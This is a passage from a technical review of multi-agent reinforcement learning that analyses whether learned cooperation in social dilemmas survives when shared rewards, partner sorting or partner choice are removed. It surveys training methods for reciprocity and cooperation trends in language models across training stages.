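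These experiments never turned the exchange off. Altmann and colleagues argue that if every agent stopped taking part, the system would return to ordinary learning and mutual defection could again be an equilibrium. In a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection would be the only equilibrium. As with an averaged team reward, if the exchange were turned off, two equally cooperative agents would keep getting the same rewards until one of them tried defecting.

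According to Altmann and colleagues' analysis, a defector still loses reward if at least one neighbour it exploits replies honestly. An experimenter could therefore also end the exchange gradually, withdrawing agents one at a time and recording when cooperation begins to fall.

### Splitting a team reward

Replacing a team reward with individual rewards is simple in Cleanup because a single agent collects each apple. In Overcooked, the original task rewards only the team, so the designer must decide who gets the 20 points for a delivery. If they go to the agent that delivers the dish, the one that filled the pot gets nothing and has a reason to compete for the plate. Giving each agent 10 points keeps the reward shared, so neither has a new reason to defect. Anyone claiming that cooperation survived individual rewards should therefore state exactly how the experimenter divided them. The same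 applies to language models trained on collective rewards.

Suppose an agent loses c points by helping, and its help produces a benefit of B points for the group, of which the helper receives a fraction s. Helping is worthwhile when B > c under a team reward, but only when sB > c under individual rewards. Switching from team to individual rewards therefore makes free-riding the better choice when sB < c < B.

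In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) built a task in which individual rewards still favour helping. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 point if both doors open. To earn that extra point, the first agent to use the key has to drop it for the other. They call the dropped key a hidden gift because an agent that finds it can't tell whether anyone left it there.

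The table compares this task with two games in which helping lowers the helper's own reward. Each row assumes that the partner uses the help.

| Task and helpful action | Change in the helper's own reward | Change in the group's total |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden gifts: drop the key after using it | +1 | +2.5 |
| The same task without the collective reward | 0 | +0.5 |
| Escape Room: pull the lever | −1 | +9 |
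| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate with a cooperator | −1 | +2 |

Without the collective reward, an agent that has opened its door gains nothing by keeping or dropping the key. Continued learning would then neither reinforce nor directly penalise the helpful habit, which might last or fade by chance. In the Escape Room and the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, individual rewards discourage helping.

Agents may not learn to help each other even when helping is rewarded. Malenfant and Richards trained nine algorithms on the hidden-gifts task, in which an agent helps by dropping a key after using it. All nine opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Methods that combine the agents' value estimates into one team value did especially badly. Their agents sometimes dropped the key early in training, but ended up either holding it or avoiding it. Training on a shared signal therefore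 did not guarantee cooperation, even though dropping the key after use lost an agent nothing.

The agents had difficulty connecting the dropped key with a reward that arrived later and depended on the partner. When Malenfant and Richards let agents observe their own previous action, a standard policy-gradient method learned to cooperate much more often than chance, though its success varied widely. The three other methods they retested still failed. If cooperation falls after a designer splits a team reward, the agents may therefore have stopped associating helping with their own reward, even though helping still increases it. An experimenter can check whether it does by calculating the helper's own reward with and without the helpful action, as in the table.

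Malenfant and Richards also report that removing one of the two rewards reduces success. They present this as a variation on the reward function and don't say whether the agents had already learned to cooperate, so it is safer to treat it as a comparison of separate runs. In Cleanup, Yang and colleagues compared separate learners trained on individual rewards with a single learner trained on the agents' joint reward, which served as an approximate upper limit on performance. The separate learners fell well short of it. Neither study trained agents on a team reward and then switched them to individual rewards.

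OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2, changed its reward sharing in the opposite direction. OpenAI called the sharing weight "team spirit", written τ, and gave each agent

(1 − τ) × its own reward + τ × the team's average reward

If one agent earns 1 point and the others earn nothing, then at τ = 0.5 that agent receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. OpenAI raised τ during training, so the agents learned first mainly from their own rewards and later from the team's. This schedule did not remove shared rewards or compare the agents with others trained without sharing. Training the final agents further while lowering τ would test removal, but even if cooperation survived, the result would need careful interpretation because all five agents win or lose the match together.

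## Removing constraints on who interacts with whom

Restricting which agents interact can make cooperation individually beneficial without changing any agent's reward function. Lifting the restriction changes the partners each agent observes, so even agents with frozen policies may act differently.

### How much sorting the Prisoner's Dilemma needs

Suppose an agent meets a partner of its own type with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a fraction x cooperates. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the average scores are:

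cooperator: 3a + (1 − a) × 3x

defector: a + (1 − a)(1 + 3x)

Cooperating earns 3a − 1 more points per round than defecting. The population mix x cancels out, so cooperating earns more whenever a is above 1/3, however many others cooperate. Under random matching, a is 0 and cooperating earns 1 point less per round. With a shared reward, the gain from cooperating was 4w − 1, so sorting with probability a gives the same incentive to cooperate as a sharing weight of w = 3a/4. Once matching is random, all three games return to the incentives worked out earlier for w = 0.

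The calculation compares two fixed types, but a learner gains from sorting only if changing its own behaviour changes whom it meets soon enough to affect the reward it trains on. Suppose the matching rule uses each agent's last action. Defecting earns 1 extra point now, but with probability a it brings a defecting partner next round instead of a cooperating one, which lowers the agent's reward in that round by 3 points whatever it does. The net gain from cooperating is therefore 3aγ − 1, where γ is the discount factor. If the new partner arrives only in the next episode, and the agent learns from one episode at a time, the 3aγ term disappears and defecting earns more.

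The rule also depends on there being other defectors to pair a defector with. A lone defector among cooperators can only meet cooperators, so sorting gives the least protection when nearly all agents cooperate.

### Training against copies

Playing against a copy looks like perfect sorting, because both sides always have the same policy. But a naive learner does not learn as if this were so. If the two sides cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the first side's expected score is

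1 − p₁ + 3p₂

When both probabilities equal p, this is 1 + 2p, which rises with cooperation. But the learner treats p₂ as fixed when it updates, so only the −p₁ term affects the update, and the learner moves towards defection. Its copy makes the same change, and both end up worse off. Self-play on individual rewards therefore doesn't favour cooperation by itself, although learners with memory can sometimes reach it, as the earlier Q-learning proof shows.

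When both sides' rewards are summed, each side trains on 2 + 2p₁ + 2p₂, and the same naive update moves towards cooperation because of the shared reward, not the copying. A program that adds both sides' rewards before updating the network is sharing rewards, even if the game gives each side its own reward, so experimenters should check their code for this.

Like other team-reward training, self-play with summed rewards gives an agent little practice with defectors, because its only partner learns to cooperate along with it. The resulting policy may cooperate with anyone, including defectors. Language models trained this way face the same risk. Training with a mixed pool of partners is one way to provide this practice.

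The meaning of "self-play" also needs checking. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for ten agents that run the same algorithm but learn separately. Those agents are not copies, and one can start defecting while the others cooperate.

### Partner choice

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the calculation above. Its agents learned only from their own scores. Each round, every agent saw the others' last actions and picked a partner, and the partner could not refuse. One network chose the partner and another chose whether to cooperate.

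The agents first learned to defect, then to pick cooperative partners and exploit them. Retaliation spread from about episode 5,000, and after about 15,000 episodes most encounters ended in mutual cooperation. By then most agents played a form of tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last action even if the partner had been playing someone else. When agents were paired at random instead of choosing partners, they quickly learned to defect and never learned to cooperate, as did two learners that always played each other.

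These were separate runs, so no population lost partner choice after learning to cooperate with it. The effect of removing it is hard to predict because of the tit-for-tat policies. Suppose a fraction f of the population copies a partner's last action, and matching becomes random. An agent that defects gains 1 point now, but with probability f its next partner defects in response, which costs it 3 points. Its gain from cooperating is therefore 3fγ − 1. At γ = 0.99, this is about 1.4 if 80% of the population retaliates, and −1 if nobody does. A population that has already learned tit-for-tat may therefore have a reason to keep cooperating under random matching, while one that starts from scratch has none.

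Agents could still gradually learn to stop retaliating. An agent that punishes a defector gains 1 point, but now has a defection on its own record and loses more than that in the next round. Once f fell below about a third, defecting would again be profitable. Anastassacos and colleagues saw this disadvantage even when agents could choose their partners. Agents that punished were less likely to attract partners in the next round, and midway through training unconditional cooperators earned the most.

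How much partner choice matters also depends on the payoffs. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren and Zeng (2024) placed 900 agents on a grid and let each decide which of its four neighbours to play. Two neighbours played only if both agreed. An agent received 1 for mutual cooperation, b for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

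| Payoff for exploiting a cooperator (b) | Cooperation with neighbour choice | Cooperation without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 1.2 | 98% | 18% |

A removal test would be worth running at b = 1.2. At b = 1.1, agents cooperated without any choice of neighbours, so cooperation that continued after choice was removed would be weak evidence about the effect of choice. At b = 1.26, cooperation was only 29% even with neighbour choice. The comparison is also limited evidence about random matching and individual rewards. Agents without choice kept the same four neighbours, which is itself a partner constraint. The training signal was not purely an individual reward, because it compared each agent's payoff with the population's average payoff for the other action.

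The option to leave a partner doesn't create cooperation on its own. Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023), in *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents that could cut or restore their connection, with 15 runs per condition. Two agents learning from scratch did not cooperate, even when they could change the connection every round. The researchers then fixed one agent to always cooperate, while still letting it learn when to connect. Its partner learned to exploit it when they could never disconnect or could do so only every other round. When they could disconnect every round, cooperation dipped after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered. The fixed cooperator chose to connect 63% of the time after its partner cooperated and 40% of the time after its partner defected. Such an agent's only defence is to leave, so removing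 that option would probably bring exploitation back.

Ueshima and colleagues also describe an experiment with people in which cooperation stayed high when participants could change partners but declined when the experimenters shuffled or fixed the pairs.

### What agents know about their partners

An experiment that removes partner choice should keep what agents know about each other the same, because this information can affect cooperation separately. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 agents choose partners and varied what the agents saw when playing. When agents saw a partner's identity as well as its last action, mutual cooperation fell below 30%. Defectors could find agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. When agents saw a partner's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation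 was above 50% even if they also knew its identity.

In another experiment, Son and colleagues matched agents at random with their neighbours in a network and showed them only the partner's last action. When each pair of agents had more than a 20% chance of being neighbours, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks with longer paths between agents produced less defection. Seeing a partner's last action was therefore not enough for cooperation to emerge when agents had many possible partners. Limiting the number of neighbours also constrains who interacts with whom, and an experimenter could remove this constraint gradually by adding links.

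Sharing information about reputations can support cooperation when agents are paired at random. Song and colleagues trained agents that learned to rate one another and shared the ratings with their neighbours. These agents cooperated in a game where one agent gives up some of its own reward to benefit another, while agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method ended up defecting. Reports that cooperation survived random matching should therefore state whether agents still had access to reputations.

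### A prediction for agents that cannot retaliate

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, come closest to predicting what happens when partner choice ends. Each agent in their model has a single probability of cooperating and no memory. A pair stays together only if both cooperated; otherwise the agent gets a new random partner. In an episode of two rounds, the learning signal in favour of cooperating is

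b × variance − 2c

Here b is the benefit a player gets when its partner cooperates, c is what a player gives up by cooperating, and the variance is in cooperation rates across the population. Variance matters because keeping a good partner helps only if a new one might be worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, b = 3 and c = 1. The variance cannot exceed 1/4, so the signal is at most −1.25 and the rule fails in two-round episodes. The rule becomes more effective in longer episodes.

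Because of the variance term, the rule also has less effect as agents become more alike. Cooperation might therefore stall or decline even with partner choice still in place, which is another reason to include a control group that keeps the constraint.

If agents always switch partners, or always stay with the same one, the average dynamics lead to pure defection from any starting mix, including a population that had become cooperative through partner choice. The decline from near-full cooperation could be very slow, as in the earlier calculation for a one-parameter learner. But the proof does not cover agents that retaliate, such as those that learned tit-for-tat in the 2019 experiments.

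### Matching like with like

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) compared random matching with assortative matching, which groups agents of similar cooperativeness. They trained populations of 50 agents that played Cleanup and Harvest in groups of five. They ranked agents in Cleanup by how many steps each had spent cleaning in its last episode, and in Harvest by how far each agent's reward fell below its group's average. The Harvest measure could also count an unskilled agent as cooperative.

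Some agents also added an intrinsic reward to their own, which a small network computed from the recent rewards of all five players. The network's weights evolved, with more successful weights replacing less successful ones. In one version, each agent had its own network, and success meant that agent's score. In another, all five players shared one network, and success meant their total score.

| Intrinsic reward | Random matching | Assortative matching |
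|---|---|---|
| None | Group total about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest | No better |
| Evolved on each agent's own score | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest | Very high in both games |
| Evolved on the group's total | Very high in both games | Not tested |

Assortative matching alone did not produce cooperation. The delay described earlier is a likely reason, because cleaning in one episode brings better partners only in the next, and the agents learned from rewards within an episode. Evolution selected on scores averaged over many episodes, so it could favour a bonus that made agents cooperative enough to be matched with good partners.

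Wang and colleagues did not change the matching after training. If an experimenter restored random matching, the agents would still have their intrinsic rewards, so lasting cooperation would not show that individual rewards alone could sustain it. Testing that would require removing the intrinsic rewards too. If they stayed and evolution continued, they would probably come to favor more selfish behavior, since separately evolved intrinsic rewards did little for cooperation under random matching.

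### Exchanging partners and restoring random matching

A limited search found no study that removed a constraint on who interacts with whom after agents had learned to cooperate under it. The comparisons above cannot show what would happen in that case, because agents trained without the constraint never learned the policies, such as tit-for-tat, that might sustain cooperation.

To find out, an experimenter could train several groups independently under the same constraint, save their policies, and run four stages, each starting from the saved policies.

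| Stage | Learning | Sign of failure | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange partners between groups | no | Scores fall although nobody exploits anyone | Poor coordination with strangers |
| Add a partner that always defects | no | Agents keep cooperating with it | Exploitability |
| Restore random matching | no | Cooperation falls at once or within a few rounds | Cooperation depended on whom the policies met |
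| Restore random matching | yes | Cooperation falls further than in a group that keeps the constraint | Renewed defection |

All the agents in the partner exchange learned to cooperate, so a fall in scores need not mean that they have become selfish. In Cleanup, two groups might have different habits about who cleans, so mixing them could leave too many cleaners or too few. Agents may also interpret reputations differently, and Song and colleagues note that one may treat a rating of 0.7 as favourable while another does not. Some of the loss may come from any change of partner, so mixing agents within each group in the same way provides a baseline.

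The added defector should defect whatever its partner does, unlike the fixed agents in one of Song and colleagues' tests. Those agents defected by default but cooperated with anyone whose reputation was high enough, so a learning agent could gain their cooperation by raising its reputation. Running this stage with and without partner choice shows whether the agents can protect themselves only by leaving a defecting partner.

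Restoring random matching can change how agents behave even when their policies are frozen. In a population of 20, for example, 16 agents might copy their partner's last action while two always cooperate and two always defect. Under random matching, the 16 copying agents end up cooperating about half the time, however cooperative they were at first, because both cooperation and defection spread among them. With partner choice, the others would seldom pick the defectors, so removing it could reduce cooperation from nearly full to 50% without any learning.

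The learning stage should start from that frozen result. If cooperation dips and then recovers, the agents were probably adjusting to unfamiliar partners. If it keeps falling while the control group's cooperation holds steady, defection has probably become more rewarding. The environment in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) would suit this test because it already has one mode where agents choose a partner by reputation for ten rounds and another where they get a random one. The experimenter would only need to switch modes partway through training.

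## Training methods meant to make cooperation last

Learning agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma can keep cooperating after a support such as shared rewards is removed only if their policies respond to defection, as the analysis of repeated games showed. Several training methods are meant to produce such policies. They differ in what agents must observe during training and in what must stay in place afterwards.

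### Retaliation has to pay as well

Agents can learn to stop retaliating if retaliation lowers their own reward. Suppose two agents play tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table, and one defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2 points each per round. If it cooperates instead, both return to 3. An agent that keeps learning on its own reward therefore has a reason to forgive whenever γ is above 1/3, and once both agents always forgive, either can defect without losing reward.

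A policy called win-stay, lose-shift avoids this problem by cooperating if both agents made the same choice in the last round and defecting otherwise. When two agents use it, a lone defection leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. The defector gains 1 point and then loses 2, so defecting doesn't increase its total discounted reward when γ is at least 1/2. The other agent also benefits from retaliating, because its partner is about to defect again and defecting too scores 1 instead of 0. The self-play Q-learners described earlier converge to this policy. But it cooperates again after every round of mutual defection, so a partner that always defects can exploit it every other round.

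Selfish learners rarely find such policies on their own. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) trained agents that remembered the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better choice in every round. The researchers therefore wrote the retaliation rule themselves.

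### Switching between a cooperative and a defecting policy

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method has four steps:

1. Train two agents on the sum of their rewards and save the cooperative policies.
2. Train two agents on individual rewards and save the defecting policies.
3. Start play with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's actions, estimate how much more reward the partner will get than if it had followed the cooperative policy, and add this to a running total called the debit.
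4. When the debit passes a threshold, play the defecting policy until the partner has lost more than α times what it gained, where α is above 1. Then clear the debit and cooperate again.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defection adds 1 to the debit, and each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2. Ignoring discounting, one round of punishment is enough at α = 1.5, and two rounds are enough at α = 3. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, without estimation errors, the partner does best by cooperating if permanent mutual defection would lower its total discounted payoff by more than its largest one-step gain divided by γ. With these payoffs, the condition is γ > 1/3, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation.

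In games with many steps, the agent estimates the debit by simulating the game many times. Half the simulations start with the partner's actual action and half with the action the cooperative policy would have chosen. All of them continue with the cooperative policies, and the debit is the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves. A partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way therefore builds up no debit. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried an agent that switched permanently to defection after any unexpected action. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored about as badly as an agent that always defected.

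The table shows average total rewards in their version of the Coin Game, with all policies frozen.

| Policy | Its score with a copy | Its score with a defector | A cooperative partner's score | A defecting partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Defecting | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Switching | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

Only the switching policy gave its partner a higher score for cooperating than for defecting. It still lost some reward to a defector, because it offered to cooperate again after each punishment.

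Lerer and Peysakhovich also froze one agent and trained a new selfish learner against it. The learner learned to exploit an agent that always cooperated, but to cooperate with the switching agent. This is close to a removal test, because the switching agent learned its cooperative policy from a shared reward that no longer applied. However, the switching agent was frozen, and its partner had never shared rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried to repeat the test in a modified Pong video game, but training was unstable at the discount rate the test needed.

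With this method, the agent needs both saved policies, a simulator of the game and a way to calculate its partner's reward even after training. In the Coin Game, a network trained to predict the debit could replace the simulator, though it worked less well.

### Learning both policies from individual rewards

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, remove the need to see the partner's reward. Their agent learns a Q-function, which estimates its own future reward for each combination of its action and its partner's. It also learns a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action. It then values an action a, with predicted response b, as

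cooperative value = Q(a, b) + α × Q(b, a)

α sets how much the partner's outcome counts. For the second term, the agent swaps the roles and uses its own Q-function to estimate what it would earn in its partner's place. To learn a defecting policy, the agent subtracts this term instead of adding it.

If α = 1 and the agent expects its partner to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative value is 3 + 3 = 6 for cooperating and 4 + 0 = 4 for defecting. These are the same values the agent would have learned by training on the sum of both scores. The swap makes sense only if the agents have the same actions and similar roles, but their payoffs can differ in size.

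The agent also decides when to switch using only its own estimates. It compares the cooperative value of what its partner did with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It adds up the shortfalls, and once the total passes a threshold, it defects for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

Morri and colleagues tested whether this agent could teach a selfish partner to cooperate. The partner learned with PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that had failed to cooperate when playing a copy of itself. The switching agent used frozen, already trained policies in one version of the test and learned its policies while playing in the other. The games were repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each agent names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both agents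 receive that amount. Otherwise, the agent that named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2.

| Game | Highest possible joint score | Two PPO agents | PPO with frozen switching agent | PPO with learning switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

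The threat of defection was essential. An agent with only the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while its PPO partner averaged 3.7.

The PPO partner trained only on its own reward, so the test shows that a selfish learner can learn to cooperate when its partner retaliates. The switching agent also received individual rewards, but its role-swapping term made it value its partner's outcome and so supported cooperation. Morri and colleagues did not remove that term and continue training, which would be necessary to test whether the agent's own cooperation lasts.

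Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-agent version of Cleanup in which agents can temporarily disable each other with a zap. The joint score averaged 14 for two PPO agents, 16 for a PPO agent paired with a switching agent, and 18 for a PPO agent paired with one that used only the cooperative policy. These differences are small compared with the variation across the five runs. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, roughly twice as many as the purely cooperative agent. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation matters less when the main difficulty is coordinating who cleans.

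The method has been designed only for two agents, and both must see the full state of the game and each other's actions. Morri and colleagues write that it needs no access to the partner's policy, but their update formula averages over the partner's action probabilities. An implementer without access to those probabilities would have to estimate them, perhaps with the model that predicts the partner's responses.

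### Advantage Alignment

Agents can also learn to retaliate if their training takes account of how their actions affect what their partner learns. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, do this by changing one quantity in an ordinary policy-gradient update. That quantity is the advantage, meaning how much better a round's actions turned out for an agent than it expected in that situation. They replace the agent's advantage at step t with

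A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ × (sum over earlier steps k of γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) × A²ₜ

- A¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage now, which is all an ordinary learner uses.
- The sum adds up the agent's past advantages, giving recent ones more weight. It is positive if the interaction has gone better than expected for the agent, and negative if it has gone worse.
- A²ₜ is the partner's advantage now, which is positive if the current actions benefit the partner.
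- β sets the strength of the added term.

The added term reinforces actions that benefit the partner when the sum is positive and actions that harm the partner when it is negative. A partner that learns from its own rewards then finds that cooperating leads to better treatment.

For example, suppose two agents currently cooperate half the time, regardless of earlier moves. Each averages 2 points per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the advantage in each round is the agent's score minus 2. Let β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent cooperated in the first round.

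If the partner defected in that round, the agent scored 0 and its past advantage is −2. The multiplier on the partner's current advantage is then 0.9 × 0.9 × (−2) = −1.62. If the partner cooperated, the agent scored 3, its past advantage is 1, and the multiplier is 0.81. In the table, the partner cooperates in the second round, so the partner's advantage is 1 if the agent cooperates and −2 if the agent defects.

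| Training and first round | A* for cooperating in round two | A* for defecting in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update, either history | 1 | 2 |
| Advantage Alignment, partner cooperated | 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 | 2 − 1.62 = 0.38 |
| Advantage Alignment, partner defected | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 | 2 + 3.24 = 5.24 |

The partner's earlier defection reverses the sign of the added term, so the update now favours defecting. If the partner defects in the second round too, the individual values change but the gap between the two actions stays the same. The policy needs memory to learn from this, because it has to distinguish the two histories.

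Duque and colleagues found that agents in a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma learned a policy that, averaged over ten seeds, was close to tit-for-tat. They also compared training methods in a negotiation game where two agents divide items that each values differently. Agents trained on summed rewards did well with copies of themselves but never retaliated when agents trained on individual rewards exploited them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted a partner that always defected. None of these agents continued learning during evaluation.

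The added term is also a support for cooperation, and an experimenter could remove it by setting β to zero and continuing to train, though Duque and colleagues did not run this test. They prove that the term has no effect at a Nash equilibrium, because every action an agent uses there has an advantage of zero. Agents that had reached a cooperative equilibrium should therefore stay there without the term. However, a game of exactly 16 rounds has a known last round, so agents that can count rounds might start to defect once the term is removed.

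Advantage Alignment needs the partner's rewards during training to estimate A²ₜ, but the trained policy needs only its memory of play. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the method to larger groups by adding one such term for each partner. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models.

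*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) adds a bonus for reciprocating to each agent's reward. Each agent keeps a balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed its partner. The bonus is this balance multiplied by the agent's current effect on its partner. After the partner defects, the balance is negative, so the agent earns a bonus by harming the partner. If cooperation depends on this bonus, it may not survive when agents receive only their individual rewards.

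### Training with a mixed pool of partners

Agents can also learn to respond to defection simply by training with varied partners, as in the experiments described earlier from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues had each agent play half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, drawn at random between 0 and 1, with one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An episode lasted 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and agents had to infer from their partner's moves what kind of partner they faced.

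The researchers tested two learning algorithms with ten seeds. Agents cooperated only when the researchers used the mixed pool, and they also learned to defect when told at the start which strategy or kind of partner they faced. Baker's agents, trained with randomised social preferences, likewise learned reciprocity only when they were uncertain about their incentives.

Weis and colleagues explain the result through mutual extortion, and tested the explanation in stages:

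1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only. It learned to identify its partner's strategy during an episode and adapt to it.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion: it behaved so that the first did best by cooperating, while taking the larger share of the reward for itself.
3. They trained two extortionate agents against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both moved towards mutual cooperation.

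Agents that know their partner's strategy from the start do not need to adapt during an episode, so their partner has no adaptation to exploit. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found a similar pattern among agents designed to anticipate their partners' learning. These agents extorted naive learners and cooperated in pools that included both types, but did not cooperate in pools of only their own type.

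The researchers left the pool of fixed strategies out of some runs from the start, so no agents learned to cooperate with it and then lost it. For one of the two algorithms, they also changed the pretraining data, so the pool was not the only difference between the runs with and without it.

The third stage suggests what might happen, because the two agents trained without any fixed strategies. They moved towards cooperation with one algorithm. With the other, a standard actor-critic method, they cooperated at first, but some runs later fell back to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. These agents had not come from the full mixed pool, so a proper removal test would start with agents that had.

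### Choosing between freezing, incentives and reciprocity

A designer who wants cooperation to continue after training has three main options.

| Approach | Main cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | The agent cannot learn to handle new conditions | A partner that keeps learning exploits unconditional cooperation |
| Keep a rare incentive | Someone must keep monitoring agents and paying or fining them | Agents learn when they can defect without penalty |
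| Train for reciprocity | Training needs varied partners or more information about them | Mistakes set off retaliation, or further learning removes it |

Freezing the agents' policies is the simplest choice when the designer controls every agent and conditions are unlikely to change. If partners can keep learning, a frozen agent needs a way to respond to defection. The experiments by Lerer and Peysakhovich and by Morri and colleagues provide the best evidence for a frozen switching policy, though only in two-agent games. The designer should test such a policy against a new learner trained to exploit it, since a test against a fixed defector may not reveal its weaknesses.

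If all agents must keep learning, a continuing incentive is safer than relying on reciprocity to last. An incentive can remain necessary even when agents rarely trigger it, as the planning agent's shrinking fines showed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains 1 point, so if one round in ten is checked, a fine above 10 points deters it. But an agent that defects once in 100 rounds would be fined only about once in 1,000. Its updates would reinforce defection between fines, so cooperation could fluctuate even though defecting loses points on average. An agent that can predict the checks can also learn to defect only in unchecked rounds.

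Another option is to share rewards permanently, but agents outside a simulation may not be able to see what others receive. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. Agents learned to cooperate this way in Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, although in Harvest those that saw the true rewards collected more. The method still requires every agent's observations and actions during training.

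Reciprocity needs less outside support, but it is harder to apply in groups. In a two-agent game, a defection can only have come from the other agent, and retaliation affects only that agent. In Cleanup, an agent that retaliates by refusing to clean reduces the apples available to everyone, including agents that cooperated.

A designer can combine the approaches by training for reciprocity with an incentive in place, then reducing the incentive in steps while the agents keep learning. At each step, the designer should measure cooperation and test frozen copies of the agents against a defector. If the agents still cooperate with one another but no longer retaliate against the defector, the incentive may be all that deters defection.

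## Language-model agents

The agents described so far began with untrained networks, so the experimenter knew what had taught them to cooperate. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, has behavior shaped by training before it plays its first game. It may cooperate because of the human writing it trained on, the example answers its developer supplied, or the ratings people gave its replies. Someone testing the finished model usually can't tell which of these mattered, and can't remove any of them.

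This limits the comparison, because every copy of the model has the same training history and none can serve as a control whose cooperation was never supported. The experimenter can still train the model on individual rewards and see whether its initial cooperation lasts. A cleaner test would first use a shared reward to teach the model to cooperate, then remove that reward.

Tests with frozen weights can be more informative than usual for language models, because they receive the rules as text. The experimenter can tell a frozen model that each player now keeps its own points and see whether it acts differently. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* reports that behaviour can depend even on the format used to ask for an action, so the prompts for shared and individual rewards should differ only in their description of the rewards.

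### Cooperation at different stages of training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to imitate example answers, and a further stage rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the models released after each of these stages in seven model families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and uses the term "aligned" for models from the last stage.

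Copies of each model played 200 rounds of several social dilemmas. Each copy was prompted to maximise its own long-run points and told that there was a 99% chance of another round. The table shows how often models cooperated when they could see the last 40 rounds, averaged over the payoff settings and the seven families.

| Game | When defecting earns more in a single round | Base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
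|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | always | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Shared resource | always | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Public goods | always | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | if someone else volunteers | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | if too few others join | 87% | 76% | 78% |

After fine-tuning, models cooperated most in Assurance, the only one of these games in which full cooperation is an equilibrium of a single round. They cooperated much less in games where defecting always earns more. We would expect this order from the payoffs, although nobody had trained these models on the games' rewards.

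The base models' figures are harder to interpret. In the donation game, an agent gives up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. Base models donated 53% to 54% of the time whether the total benefit was 1.1 or 2.4 times the amount given up, close to the rate expected from random choice. Some of the apparent loss of cooperation may therefore come from models that had no tendency to cooperate in that game to begin with.

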